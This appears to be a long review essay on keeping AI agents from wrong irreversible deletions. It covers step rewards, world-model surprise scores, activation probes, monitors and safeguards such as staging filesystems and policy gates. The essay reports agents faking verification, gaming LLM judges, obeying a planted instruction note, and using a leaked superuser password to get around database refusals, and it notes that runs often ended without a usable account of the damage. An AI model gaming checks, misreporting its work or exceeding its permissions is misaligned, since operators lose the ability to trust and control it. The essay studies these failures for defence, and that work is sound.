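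An outcome reward can also train an agent not to admit its mistakes, as *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) explains. In Zhu's experiments, the agent writes a database query, sees the result, and states whether it believes its answer is correct. If the answer is wrong and the agent admits it, the run still scores below average, so training makes the admission less likely along with the mistake. Zhu adds a bonus of 0.1 when the agent judges its answer correctly, and drops the bonus for the last third of training. Under outcome reward alone, 44.4% of the answers that the larger of two Qwen models flagged as wrong were actually right. With the bonus, that fell to 7.7%, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.5%.

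The published averages suggest that the agent trained with the bonus learned to declare success almost every time rather than to recognise trouble. It flagged only about 2% of its answers, although 23.5% were wrong. The agent trained on outcomes alone flagged about 6% and caught more of its own mistakes, roughly 3.5 per 100 answers against 1.5. When three-quarters of the answers are right, an agent can earn most of the bonus by nearly always declaring success. That would be the wrong lesson for deletions, where a missed mistake usually does far more harm than a false alarm. A bonus that weighted the two errors by the harm they cause might avoid this.

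### Checks that check nothing

An agent rewarded for checking may learn to do the least that counts as a check. This risk is greatest when the reward depends on form. For example, *SEARL* (2026) gives a planning reward if a program can parse the plan into executable subtasks, but a bad plan can meet that condition.

Agents already run checks that verify nothing, even when checks aren't rewarded. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fetched a web page to find an item in a ranked list. The fetch returned a fragment of the introduction and none of the list. The agent wrote that the article stated the answer directly, added a made-up gallery number, and announced "I've got everything verified now". A rule that rewarded any fetch before an answer would have rewarded this behavior.

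Stricter definitions help somewhat. Under the instructions for a verifying agent reproduced in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a check that failed to run proves nothing, and looking without finding a fault isn't proof either. If the decisive check is impossible, the agent must report the result as unverified. These rules would disqualify the empty fetch. They would be less likely to disqualify a check that confirms only the volume's name, because that check does run properly.

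Another safeguard ties credit to evidence. *VICT* (2026) splits the final test of a task into parts, such as whether a flight booking is complete and whether it is within budget, and credits only the steps that it can trace to one of those parts. Reading a volume's contents therefore earns no credit unless the developer adds a part that checks whether the agent looked before deleting.

The best way to test a check is probably to change its result and see whether the agent acts differently. Meng and colleagues do this to evaluate their agents, but not to train them. In one case they removed the passage that gave a museum founder's birthplace. Their agent replied that the evidence no longer gave a birthplace, while the baseline still named the original city. Across four kinds of edit that should have changed the answer, their agent responded correctly 69.4% of the time and the baseline 63.8%.

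A developer could turn this into a reward for the storage example. The agent would run twice from the same point, once with an empty volume and once with a volume full of invoices. It would earn the reward only if it deleted the empty volume and stopped before deleting the full one. An agent that checked only the name couldn't tell the two runs apart and would earn nothing. Each training example would take about twice as much computation. No published study has yet trained an agent this way, or with any other step reward aimed specifically at how it responds to an expectation violation. The gains reported for chores, database queries and quiz questions are indirect evidence at best.

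### Graders that miss the same contradiction

A language model grading an agent's run may overlook the same things the agent did, such as files that appear on line 400 of the output. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as graders. The best, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but located the first mistake in only 65.8% of runs. It was biased towards calling steps correct, and the best open model was even more so. Stronger graders have come out since, but they will be judging stronger agents, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

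Training makes a grader's blind spots worse because the agent learns to exploit them. In one of Choudhury's experiments, the score from the process reward model kept climbing while the agent's real success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Scores from several reward models trained on different parts of the data also kept rising, so comparing them did not reveal the problem. In the reinforcement-learning experiments behind *Gaia2* (2026), agents learned to fill their tool calls with strings of increasingly complex code, until the language model judging them passed work that should have failed. Adding a style check fixed that particular exploit.

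Wrong labels do damage even if nobody exploits them. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the score on the harder question set dropped from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as the baseline.

Defenders of step rewards can reasonably reply that a grader used in training doesn't have to discover the contradiction itself. If the developer put the invoices on the volume, the training software can simply check whether the agent listed that volume before deleting it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally for replacing learned graders with programmed checks of each step. A critic that interrupts a working agent doesn't have the developer's information about what is really there. But the reply covers only contradictions that a developer thought to plant. A rule that rewarded listings would also have rewarded a useless listing by the agent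 that mistook a user's profile folder for a backup.

### How step rewards can distort training

Even an accurate step reward can do harm if it is the wrong size. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a penalty for unproductive steps. A penalty of one-fortieth of the success reward clearly improved results, one-hundredth made no difference, and one-tenth destabilized training. The penalty also applied to repeated observations, which makes sense for an agent wandering around a web shop. But an agent that lists a volume, does an hour of other work, and lists it again just before deleting would lose reward whenever nothing had changed, which is most of the time.

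The closest anyone has come to rewarding expectations themselves is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). Its agents predicted features of their next observation, such as their location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared each prediction with what appeared and rewarded improvements in accuracy from one step to the next. Agents trained with this frequent reward collapsed. The title refers to an old puzzle about creatures that want only to avoid surprise and should therefore sit in a dark room. Similarly, an agent rewarded for correct predictions has a reason not to open the volume, because it might predict the contents wrongly.

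However, the paper blames the way the reward entered training more than the predictions. Its agents learned through GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts a group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all succeed and earn 10, and one of them also earns a bonus of 0.1. That rollout scores about 1.73, the same as if it had succeeded and the other three had failed. A bonus that looks negligible beside the final reward can therefore affect training as much as success does when the outcomes are equal.

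In the storage example, checking would usually not change the outcome, since nearly every volume is the right one. A small reward for checking could then strongly affect what an agent learns, whether its checks are real or empty. That is a reason to penalize unchecked deletions instead of rewarding checks. An agent can collect a reward by repeatedly listing volumes, including ones it does not intend to delete, but it avoids the penalty only by looking at the volume it is about to delete.

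## The case for better predictive models, and for reading them with probes

The *Dark Room* agents earned a reward for predicting well, and their training collapsed. A network can also learn to predict without a reward. It predicts what will follow from a situation and an action, and training adjusts it to reduce the difference between its prediction and what happened. Some researchers want to train agents' world models directly this way, because an agent that predicts nothing can't be surprised. They would then measure the model's errors while the agent works, and use probes to read what the agent doesn't put into words.

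A language model already makes predictions, since it assigns a probability to each word it reads. A developer could add up the surprisal of a tool's output and stop the agent when the total is high. This would fail in the storage example. One file on the volume might have a name containing 32 random hexadecimal digits, which carry 128 bits of surprisal, about 25 times the 5.2 bits from finding any files at all. The agent would stop even if the file were an ordinary log. Researchers therefore prefer models that predict a summary of what comes next and leave out the unpredictable details.

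### Surprise scores in learned world models

Most of this work is in robotics. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learns from recorded video and actions. Its encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, the latent state z. Its predictor takes recent latent states and the current action, and produces a guess ẑ at the next latent state. The surprise score is the squared distance between the guess and what the encoder makes of the real next frame:

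surprise = ‖ẑ − z‖²

Training minimises this distance over the recorded runs. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the score would equal surprisal apart from a constant and a scale factor. Real errors are less regular, so an error in a feature that is always noisy can add as much to the score as an error in a feature that is almost always predicted correctly, even though the second error is far more surprising.

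The encoder could also give every frame the same 192 numbers. The prediction would then always be right, and unexpected events would never produce a prediction error. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues add a second term to the training loss, which penalises latent states that don't spread out like a bell curve.

Even so, the encoder discards a lot of information. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the researchers could recover the cube's position from the latent state almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997) but almost nothing about its orientation (0.06). If somebody spun the cube in place, the surprise score would probably barely change. An encoder for file systems could similarly keep a volume's name and size but lose what the files are. Developers even have a reason to accept such losses, because when Maes and colleagues also trained their model to reconstruct the full picture,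 its success rate at pushing a block into place fell from 96% to 86%.

### Teleported and recoloured objects

Maes and colleagues tested the model's surprise with the violation-of-expectation method from infant research. They used three simulated settings: a dot that travels between two rooms, a T-shaped block that the agent pushes, and the robot arm with its cube. In some runs an object suddenly changed colour, and in others it jumped to a random place, which no action could have caused. Surprise rose significantly after the jump in all three settings, but rose less, and not significantly, after the colour change. Two rival models reacted significantly to both events in the first two settings, but neither reacted consistently to either event in the robot-arm setting.

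*Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on 100 matched events per setting and compares LeWorldModel with a successor, Fork-JEPA. The table gives each model's average surprise as a multiple of its own ordinary error, calculated from the published averages.

| Setting | Model | Colour change | Jump | Jump relative to colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | LeWorldModel | 23 | 30 | 1.3 |
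| Two rooms | Fork-JEPA | 59 | 444 | 7.5 |
| Block pushing | LeWorldModel | 80 | 202 | 2.5 |
| Block pushing | Fork-JEPA | 68 | 232 | 3.4 |
| Robot arm | LeWorldModel | 139 | 261 | 1.9 |
| Robot arm | Fork-JEPA | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |

Fork-JEPA separates impossible changes from cosmetic ones better than LeWorldModel in every setting, and by a very wide margin in the two-room setting. But with either model, a typical colour change would trigger an alarm set at ten times the ordinary error. To ignore colour changes and still catch impossible ones in the two-room setting, a developer using Fork-JEPA would have to set the threshold between 59 and 444 times the ordinary error, and could only find that range by staging both kinds of event beforehand. With LeWorldModel, that range almost disappears.

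These figures are also hard to reconcile with the first study, where colour changes had little effect. Wu and colleagues recoloured a different object in the block-pushing task, but that can't explain the discrepancy in the two-room task.

Whether a detail is cosmetic depends on the task. A robot can usually ignore colour, but in a cloud account a slightly different name may be the only visible sign that the agent has the wrong storage volume. A model that has learned to ignore names would miss it.

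### Actions that the logs never show

Fork-JEPA grew out of a problem with recorded data. A log shows one action in each situation, whereas an agent choosing what to do has to compare several. Suppose the result y depends on the situation s and the action a like this:

y = u(s) + B·a

Here u(s) is the situation's contribution to the result, and B is how the result responds to the action. If the agent in the logs always took the same action in the same situation, no amount of logged data can separate u from B, so a model can fit every recorded step and still be unable to predict what other actions would have done.

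Wu and colleagues get around this with forks. They save the state of a simulator, run the recorded action a, restore the state, and run a different action a′. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the situation's contribution:

y(a) − y(a′) = B·(a − a′)

The model then trains to match these measured differences as well as the ordinary recordings. A thousand forks add only about 0.5% to a typical dataset.

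In the two rooms, LeWorldModel's predictions of the next state scored 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its predictions of the difference between two actions scored −0.10. Fork-JEPA raised the second score to 0.69. In another simulated world, where the rules of movement change between hidden zones, 60% more recorded data raised LeWorldModel's success at crossing zones from 35% to 38%. Adding forks to the original data instead raised it to 48%.

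An agent's logs probably have the same gap. Nearly all the deletions in them went fine, so a model trained on them learns that deletions go fine. With a disposable disk, a developer could take a snapshot, run the plain rmdir command, restore the snapshot, and run rmdir with the options that delete everything without asking. The resulting data would show what each version destroys. Cursor's agent lacked that knowledge when its misquoted command wiped a drive. All the experiments by Wu and colleagues involved simulated motion, so it is a guess that forks would work as well for commands. But disks, unlike physical robots, can be saved and restored easily and exactly.

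### A robot that stops when its model fails

A surprise score is a single number that doesn't show what went wrong. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that a person can read. Its agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, starts with a physics engine that covers motion and contact but not glue, wind or boiling water. The agent writes the missing mechanisms as Python code, estimates unknown quantities such as how long the glue takes to set, and simulates its plans before carrying them out.

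The agent attaches true-or-false tests, called *predicates*, to the steps of a plan to specify the outcomes it expects. After it lifts one of two glued blocks, for example, Attached(a, b) should be true. Its sensors are noisy, so it evaluates each predicate on 16 samples from its current beliefs and counts the predicate as unmet if it holds in fewer than half. An unmet predicate halts the plan by default. The agent can then change the plan, run an experiment, re-estimate its quantities or rewrite the code. The *EMPIRIC* agent can therefore conclude that its model of the world is wrong, whereas PLANEX, the 1972 supervisor, could only look for a different plan. However, the *EMPIRIC* agent can also switch off the halting or leave out the predicates.

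These tests come after each step has run, which is too late for a deletion. The way the agent chooses its experiments would be more useful. It prefers an experiment whose result its rival hypotheses disagree about. Let r be the probability that a predicate comes out true under a given hypothesis, and let H(r) be the uncertainty of that yes-or-no answer in bits. The expected information is

information = H(average r) − average H(r)

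In the storage example, the weights are the 2% chance that the agent has the wrong volume and the 98% chance that it has the right one. Listing the files is expected to remove about 0.09 of the agent's 0.14 bits of uncertainty, or about two-thirds. Checking that the volume exists removes none, because the answer is the same under both hypotheses. The formula would also have given zero for Gemini CLI's look at the original folder. The formula works only if the agent has thought of the right hypotheses.

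The agent succeeded in all 25 runs across five simulated tasks, while three alternatives succeeded in 14, 16 and 16. In the most relevant task, the agent had to release balloons so that a box would float at a certain height. The agent cannot undo a release, and a balloon that hits the ceiling bursts. The full system succeeded in all five runs of this task, compared with two without its fitted estimates and three without explicit uncertainty. Every failure was a burst balloon. In one failure, the agent trusted a simulation that predicted 15 millimetres of clearance, even though its earlier overshoots had been larger. The full system used its past errors to reject a release with such a small margin.

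An agent about to delete something could do the same, and demand more evidence if its recent predictions about the system had been wrong. But Liang and colleagues did not test the halting by itself, so the results support careful modelling before irreversible actions more than they support stopping when a prediction fails. The modelling also takes time. A typical run lasted 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the simplest alternative.

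### Teaching language models to predict what comes back

For a language-model agent, the next observation is usually text, so it can learn to predict observations in the same way that it learned to write. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration they have the model propose several other actions, carry those out too, and record what happens. The model then trains to minimise

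L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the text that came back after action a in situation s. L is simply the total surprisal of the results. Afterwards the same network trains on the experts' actions. Since the recorded alternatives include mistakes, the model gets to see the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking form. Gemini CLI's agent might have done better with more practice of this kind, because it carried on as though a failed command had worked.

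This training beat demonstrations alone in all eight environments and for all three models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points, with the largest on WebShop, where the smallest model went from 41.8% to 60.2%. On ALFWorld chores unlike those in training, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 63.3% to 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the alternative actions only as examples of worse choices, without showing their results. On WebShop, that raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 47.3% to 53.1%, while learning to predict the results raised it to 58.6%. Models apparently learn more from seeing what an action does than from learning that an expert would not have chosen it.

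All these figures measure task success. A model with better predictions can succeed more often by choosing better actions, without becoming more likely to stop when a prediction fails. The choice of training data also matters. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, attempts each task four times and trains on three results from the highest-scoring attempt. This keeps the training set small, but it discards the failed attempts, where contradictions are probably most common.

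*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that studied belief inertia, trains agents to put their predictions into words. The agents see pictures of puzzles, rooms and robot arms. Before each action, an agent describes the current scene and predicts the next one. A language model compares both statements with the simulator's true state, and the agent earns a reward for accuracy. In some tasks, the language model extracts facts from the statements and a program checks them. A 3-billion-parameter model's average score over five kinds of task rose from 0.21 to 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.

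The reward for accuracy accounts for little of that gain. Free-form reasoning with ordinary training reached 0.67, and requiring a description and a prediction raised the score to 0.76. The last 0.06 came from rewarding accuracy and from a finer method of assigning credit to each turn. Requiring only a description scored 0.56 and requiring only a prediction scored 0.68, so an agent seems to need both. Rewarding prediction made training collapse in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* but not in *VAGEN*, perhaps because the agents in *VAGEN* did not learn through GRPO.

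They did learn to exploit the judge, though. Some earned the reward with generic statements that were broadly true of many scenes, with little attention to the one in front of them. An agent about to delete a volume could similarly predict that the volume will no longer be available, and nothing it finds on the volume would contradict that. It would help to require, as Oh and colleagues do, that each suspicion point to a particular part of the action, and to reward only predictions that some check could prove false.

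### Reading activations with probes

A model may also represent a fact without ever writing it down. To build a probe for whether a volume is full, a researcher runs the model on many examples where the answer is known and saves the activations x from one of its layers. The researcher then fits two things, a list of weights w and a constant b, so that

P(full | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

matches the known answers as closely as possible. The model itself does not change. If the probe is accurate on examples it has never seen, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Whether the model does anything with the fact is a separate matter.

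In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. Probes could still read which pieces stood on which squares, though simple linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that linear probes worked well when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher trained it to detect the wrong version of a fact. Li and colleagues also altered the network's activations to represent a different board, and its choice of moves changed to match, which showed that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves.

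Without such an experiment, a probe can be badly misleading. In the two rooms, Maes and colleagues could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel as accurately as from a rival model, yet LeWorldModel planned worse. In the world with hidden zones, Wu and colleagues could tell the zone from the activations of a model called LpWM 96.6% of the time, and from Fork-JEPA's activations 88.4% of the time. Yet LpWM crossed between zones in only 41% of trials, compared with 68% for Fork-JEPA. An agent's activations might likewise show clearly that a volume is full while the agent deletes it. Similarly, agents in *SEAM* (2026) carried out 16% to 68% of the harmful tasks that the same model, when asked separately, had said to stop.

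This objection has less force for an engineer who wants to halt the agent from outside. A monitor that reads "full" from the activations can block the deletion whether or not the agent was going to use that fact, provided the monitor is right often enough.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how often that might be, although it concerns unethical behaviour rather than contradictions. It consists of 1,000 paired sequences of actions, such as the steps of a university admissions process, and half of them end in something unethical. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. Scores combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad sequences caught. People scored 0.907. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774, below Gemma 3 27B (0.839), which read the steps and answered directly. Calling every sequence unethical would score 0.667, the same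 as the smallest model, so the probe beat that baseline, but not by much. These results don't show that asking a model works better than probing it, since the two methods ran on different models.

The benchmark's even split between good and bad requests also makes every monitor look better than it would in practice. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of bad requests and clears 90% of good ones. If 8% of requests are bad, only 44% of its alarms are correct. In the storage example, where 2% of deletions target the wrong volume, about 16% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An engineer who got five false alarms for every real one might soon stop reading the alarms.

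A monitor's accuracy also depends on when it reads the probe. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applies probes throughout a model's written reasoning to predict whether its final response will be harmful. The highest reading in the reasoning had a median of 0.80 for harmful responses and 0.005 for harmless ones, while the reading at the last word barely separated them. Using the highest reading could help catch an agent that briefly registers the invoices and then convinces itself they are leftovers. But over a long run it would also pick up flukes. A probe that misfires once in a thousand readings has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in 500.

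Both of these studies try to detect coming harm, but an agent that deletes the wrong volume by mistake may show no sign of it. A probe for contradictions would need different examples. A developer could give the agent the same instruction many times, vary only whether the listing is empty or full, and label the runs accordingly. The probe might then learn only to detect the word "invoice", so it would also have to work on other kinds of contradiction, such as a missing virtual machine or two paths that lead to one folder.

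Such a probe could also help explain the belief inertia in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. If the probe can decode the correct fact from the agents' activations, the agents took in the observation but failed to use it, and training should focus on how they respond to what they observe. If it can't, the agents may never have taken in the observation, though a badly chosen probe would also fail.

### When the predictions are good

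High average accuracy can hide a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that could not exist, and many of the routes failed when the networks were forced to detour. Surprises, like detours, take an agent away from the situations it has practised.

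*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests this more directly. A person or a model first explores a small grid world with no goal. In one type of task, the rules change partway through and the player has to spot the change. Few tests come closer to the skill an agent needs before it deletes something. People did better on the benchmark as a whole than three leading models of the time, though that was over a year ago and newer models have probably closed some of the gap.

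Average accuracy is a particularly poor guide to safety when the dangerous case is rare. In the storage example, a model that always predicts an empty listing is right 97% of the time. Making it more accurate on ordinary volumes would not improve safety.

Finding the files would produce high surprisal under that crude model, but might not under a better one. Suppose the agent's model has learned to recognise volumes that are in use from their size and creation date, and it predicts with 95% confidence that this one contains files. When the agent lists the contents and finds files, the surprisal is only 0.07 bits, so a monitor that checks only for surprisal allows the deletion. The model's prediction contradicts the engineer's statement that the volume is empty. To catch this, the agent or its monitor has to compare the prediction with the assumption behind the deletion, which it can do before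 listing the files.

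## The case for protection that does not depend on the agent

The remedies so far work only if the agent, a grader or a monitor reading activations notices the files. Better noticing makes wrong deletions less likely, but some engineers assume that noticing will still sometimes fail. They add protections that reduce the loss from a wrong deletion or take away the agent's power to delete the volume at all.

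Zhong and colleagues concluded from 290 user reports that written instructions cannot reliably prevent agents' mistakes and that control over files should move from the agent to the filesystem.

### Six safeguards

A credential, such as an access token, determines what an agent can reach. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab reports that the PocketOS agent found an account-wide token. A token limited to staging should have made Railway refuse the deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume.

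Staging a write means holding the change in a separate area until somebody commits it. A snapshot is a copy of an earlier state. It has to be taken before the write because, as *CoAgent* (2026) points out, a command that drops a database contains nothing that can rebuild it. Each CoAgent tool therefore has one part that saves what an undo will need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it on request. With delayed deletion, the provider keeps deleted data for a while. Railway keeps it for 48 hours, but the database ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for only eight minutes by default.

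| Safeguard | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Writes outside the agent's permitted area | Mistakes inside that area |
| Separate environments | A staging task that would reach production | Mistakes in production work |
| Staged writes | Changes that a reviewer rejects before the commit | Changes that the reviewer wrongly accepts |
| Snapshots | Damage that somebody notices while the copy exists | Leaks, and work done since the snapshot |
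| Delayed deletion | Deletions that somebody notices in time | Overwrites, and deletions noticed too late |
| Approval by a person or a second model | Commands that look dangerous | Commands that look routine |

### What decides the damage in a database

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, asked whether the damage depends mostly on the model, on the safeguards around the database, or on the database engine (the software that stores the data). They wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting any data and registered them publicly on 8 October 2026.

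One part of the study used a script instead of a model to make 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, in four database engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The script repeated them under different permissions, with and without a backup.

In the other part, agents worked on nine engines in 9,468 runs. The main runs used four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B), and smaller tests used two other Qwen models. The agents worked for a simulated online shop with separate production and staging data, and their tasks contained hazards that nobody mentioned. One task was to clean up staging, and another was to free space on a nearly full disk.

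Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth production record as under legal hold so they could tell whether those records survived. They also planted a full backup of the orders table beside the original, the password of a superuser (an account with unrestricted rights) in another table, and a support note with instructions for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders.

A program then compared the database before and after each run, ignoring what the agent said it had done. A run counted as a permanent loss if a marked record was missing or altered beyond what the task called for, and the engine's recovery tools could not restore it.

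The table shows the share of runs with a permanent loss. Each figure is based on about 432 runs. "Default" is the engine as it ships. "Restricted" gives the agent an account with only the rights that an application needs, mostly as the vendor recommends. The last two columns leave out runs that lost only the backup copy.

| Engine | Default | Restricted | Default, original records | Restricted, original records |
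|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

SQLite lost marked records in 15.5% of runs, but it has no user accounts to restrict. The default loss rate ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models, and varied about as much across database engines. The ratio of the two spreads was 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.39, so neither the choice of model nor the choice of engine clearly mattered more.

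Agents working on Cassandra destroyed marked records in 14.4% of default runs, but everything was recovered from the snapshots Cassandra takes before it empties or drops a table. In the scripted part, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and engine caused permanent loss without backups, and none did with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. That result mainly confirms that the vendors' backup procedures work, because the shop did no new business between the backup and the mistake.

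Restricted accounts helped less than it appears from the first two columns. Of the 392 default runs with a permanent loss, 215 lost only the backup copy, mostly in a tidying task that named the tables to keep and didn't mention the copy. Restriction eliminated losses of original records on Valkey and Kafka, where it removed the commands that had caused most of them. It barely changed those losses on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, where the account could still delete or alter records. On those four, a third to just over half of the default losses of original records came from agents obeying the planted note.

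Agents also worked around refusals. In the disk-space task, they deleted rows from a table after the engine refused to let them empty or drop it, in 6 of 36 runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In the main restricted runs, agents saw the superuser's password 106 times and used it 24 times, mostly to make a change the engine had just refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. These agents could have taken a refusal as a sign that they had misjudged their authority, but they treated it as an obstacle. At least a fifth of the damaging runs ended without a usable account of the damage, so an operator should compare the data before and after a run instead of asking the agent.

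Kaya and colleagues list their departures from the registered plan. They narrowed the scripted part to four engines. They tested recovery on Cassandra and ClickHouse only after seeing the first results, so the zero for Cassandra comes from a late addition. They added the separate count of original records even later, and they did not report the human audit they had planned. Three of the seven hypotheses passed their registered tests. Two of these passed largely because of how the conditions were defined, and the third passed only under its original measure.

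Some figures also reflect the test set-up. Valkey opens every connection in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data, so 23 of its 57 default losses came from commands meant for staging. MySQL's losses may be too high because the test software had erased a log that real servers often keep. Each engine had only about a dozen independent tasks, so no single engine's improvement in original records is statistically secure. The models were also small, and leading models might make fewer of these mistakes. The results for snapshots and backups depend much less on the model, because a restored table is the same regardless of which model dropped it.

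### A filesystem that can take back a command

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that stages all of an agent's changes to files. The agent sees its changes as though they were real, but the user's files stay the same until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before letting the agent open sensitive files. The user's answer applies to the file, whichever command tries to open it.

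To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-style checker that deleted source files. In some tasks the agent could have found the damage by reading a script, and in others a compiled program concealed it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user. With YoloFS, the real files survived all 11 tasks, and in eight of them the agent recognised the damage and reversed it without being told to look for it.

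In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and explained them away. In one, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent took this for normal deployment behaviour. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test had no real user and didn't measure how often one would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot.

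Still, the eight corrections are among the best evidence that agents will respond to a contradiction if something shows it to them. If deletions are staged, even estimate-verify-update, which runs only after an action, would be in time to prevent a loss.

The extra protection did not slow routine work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

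YoloFS covers only files. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) extend staging to messages and other outward actions, which wait in an outbox until the whole task passes a check. They tested it on 45 workflows designed to end in a violation, such as a secret from a log reaching a chat channel through a summary. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything took effect, while the versions of existing defences they built for comparison stopped 14.

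### Writing the rule out in full

A company can also put a gate in front of the agent's tools. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested two general models and 22 *decision models*, which answer a typed question with a probability and generate no text. For each proposed action, a model scored rules such as "permanently deletes data", and ordinary code then decided whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing such a gate.

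The test set had 2,643 synthetic tool calls, including harmless lookalikes such as a dry run of a deletion. Beno compared rules written as one-sentence definitions with the same rules plus examples and counterexamples. The table shows the results for Jev 1.14, the model the company chose for its product.

| Measure | Definition only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, main test | 89.3% | 98.2% |
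| Harmless actions interrupted, main test | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Hazards detected, new scenarios | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Harmless actions interrupted, new scenarios | 25.0% | 6.7% |

In the main test, all 23 models that were still available detected more hazards with the examples, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. With definitions alone, Jev's false-alarm rate was 2.5% for each rule, but 23 rules applied to every action, so false alarms interrupted nearly a third of harmless actions.

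The strongest models did almost as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, so they seem to have needed to learn where a rule's boundary lay rather than which words to look for. But part of the gain comes from how the calls were labelled. Other language models labelled them using the fuller boundaries, so a model given only the short definition could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of it. The interruption rates come from only 252 harmless actions in the main test and 60 in the new scenarios.

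Beno left out labels that could not be determined from the tool call alone. The call is enough to apply a rule against permanent deletion to the storage volume, because deleting the volume is permanent whether it is empty or full. The gate would therefore prompt the user in both cases.

### What the command doesn't show

A gate that tried to ask only about full volumes would need to see what is on them. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give a short proof. Suppose the right answer to "delete volume 7" is *allow* when the volume is empty and *deny* when it is full. A gate that reads only the command receives the same input both times and gives the same answer, so it is wrong once. Guessing does not help. If the gate allows the command with probability q, its expected number of correct answers over the two cases is

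q + (1 − q) = 1

A more intelligent model gets the same score, because the missing fact isn't in its input.

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether four small models could judge commands to industrial machines with and without information about the machine's state. They used 15 pairs of cases with opposite right answers, such as setting a machine's speed while its safety light beam was either clear or blocked. Without the state, none of the models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the safety rules. With the state, the models got both answers right in 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the pairs, so a gate that has the state may still fail to use it.

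This limit applies to *CARE* (2026), which evaluates each shell command in isolation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks the system's state and the agent's earlier actions before it allows a change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work runs, this model now receives the project's Git status, which lists the work at risk.

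### Approval by habit

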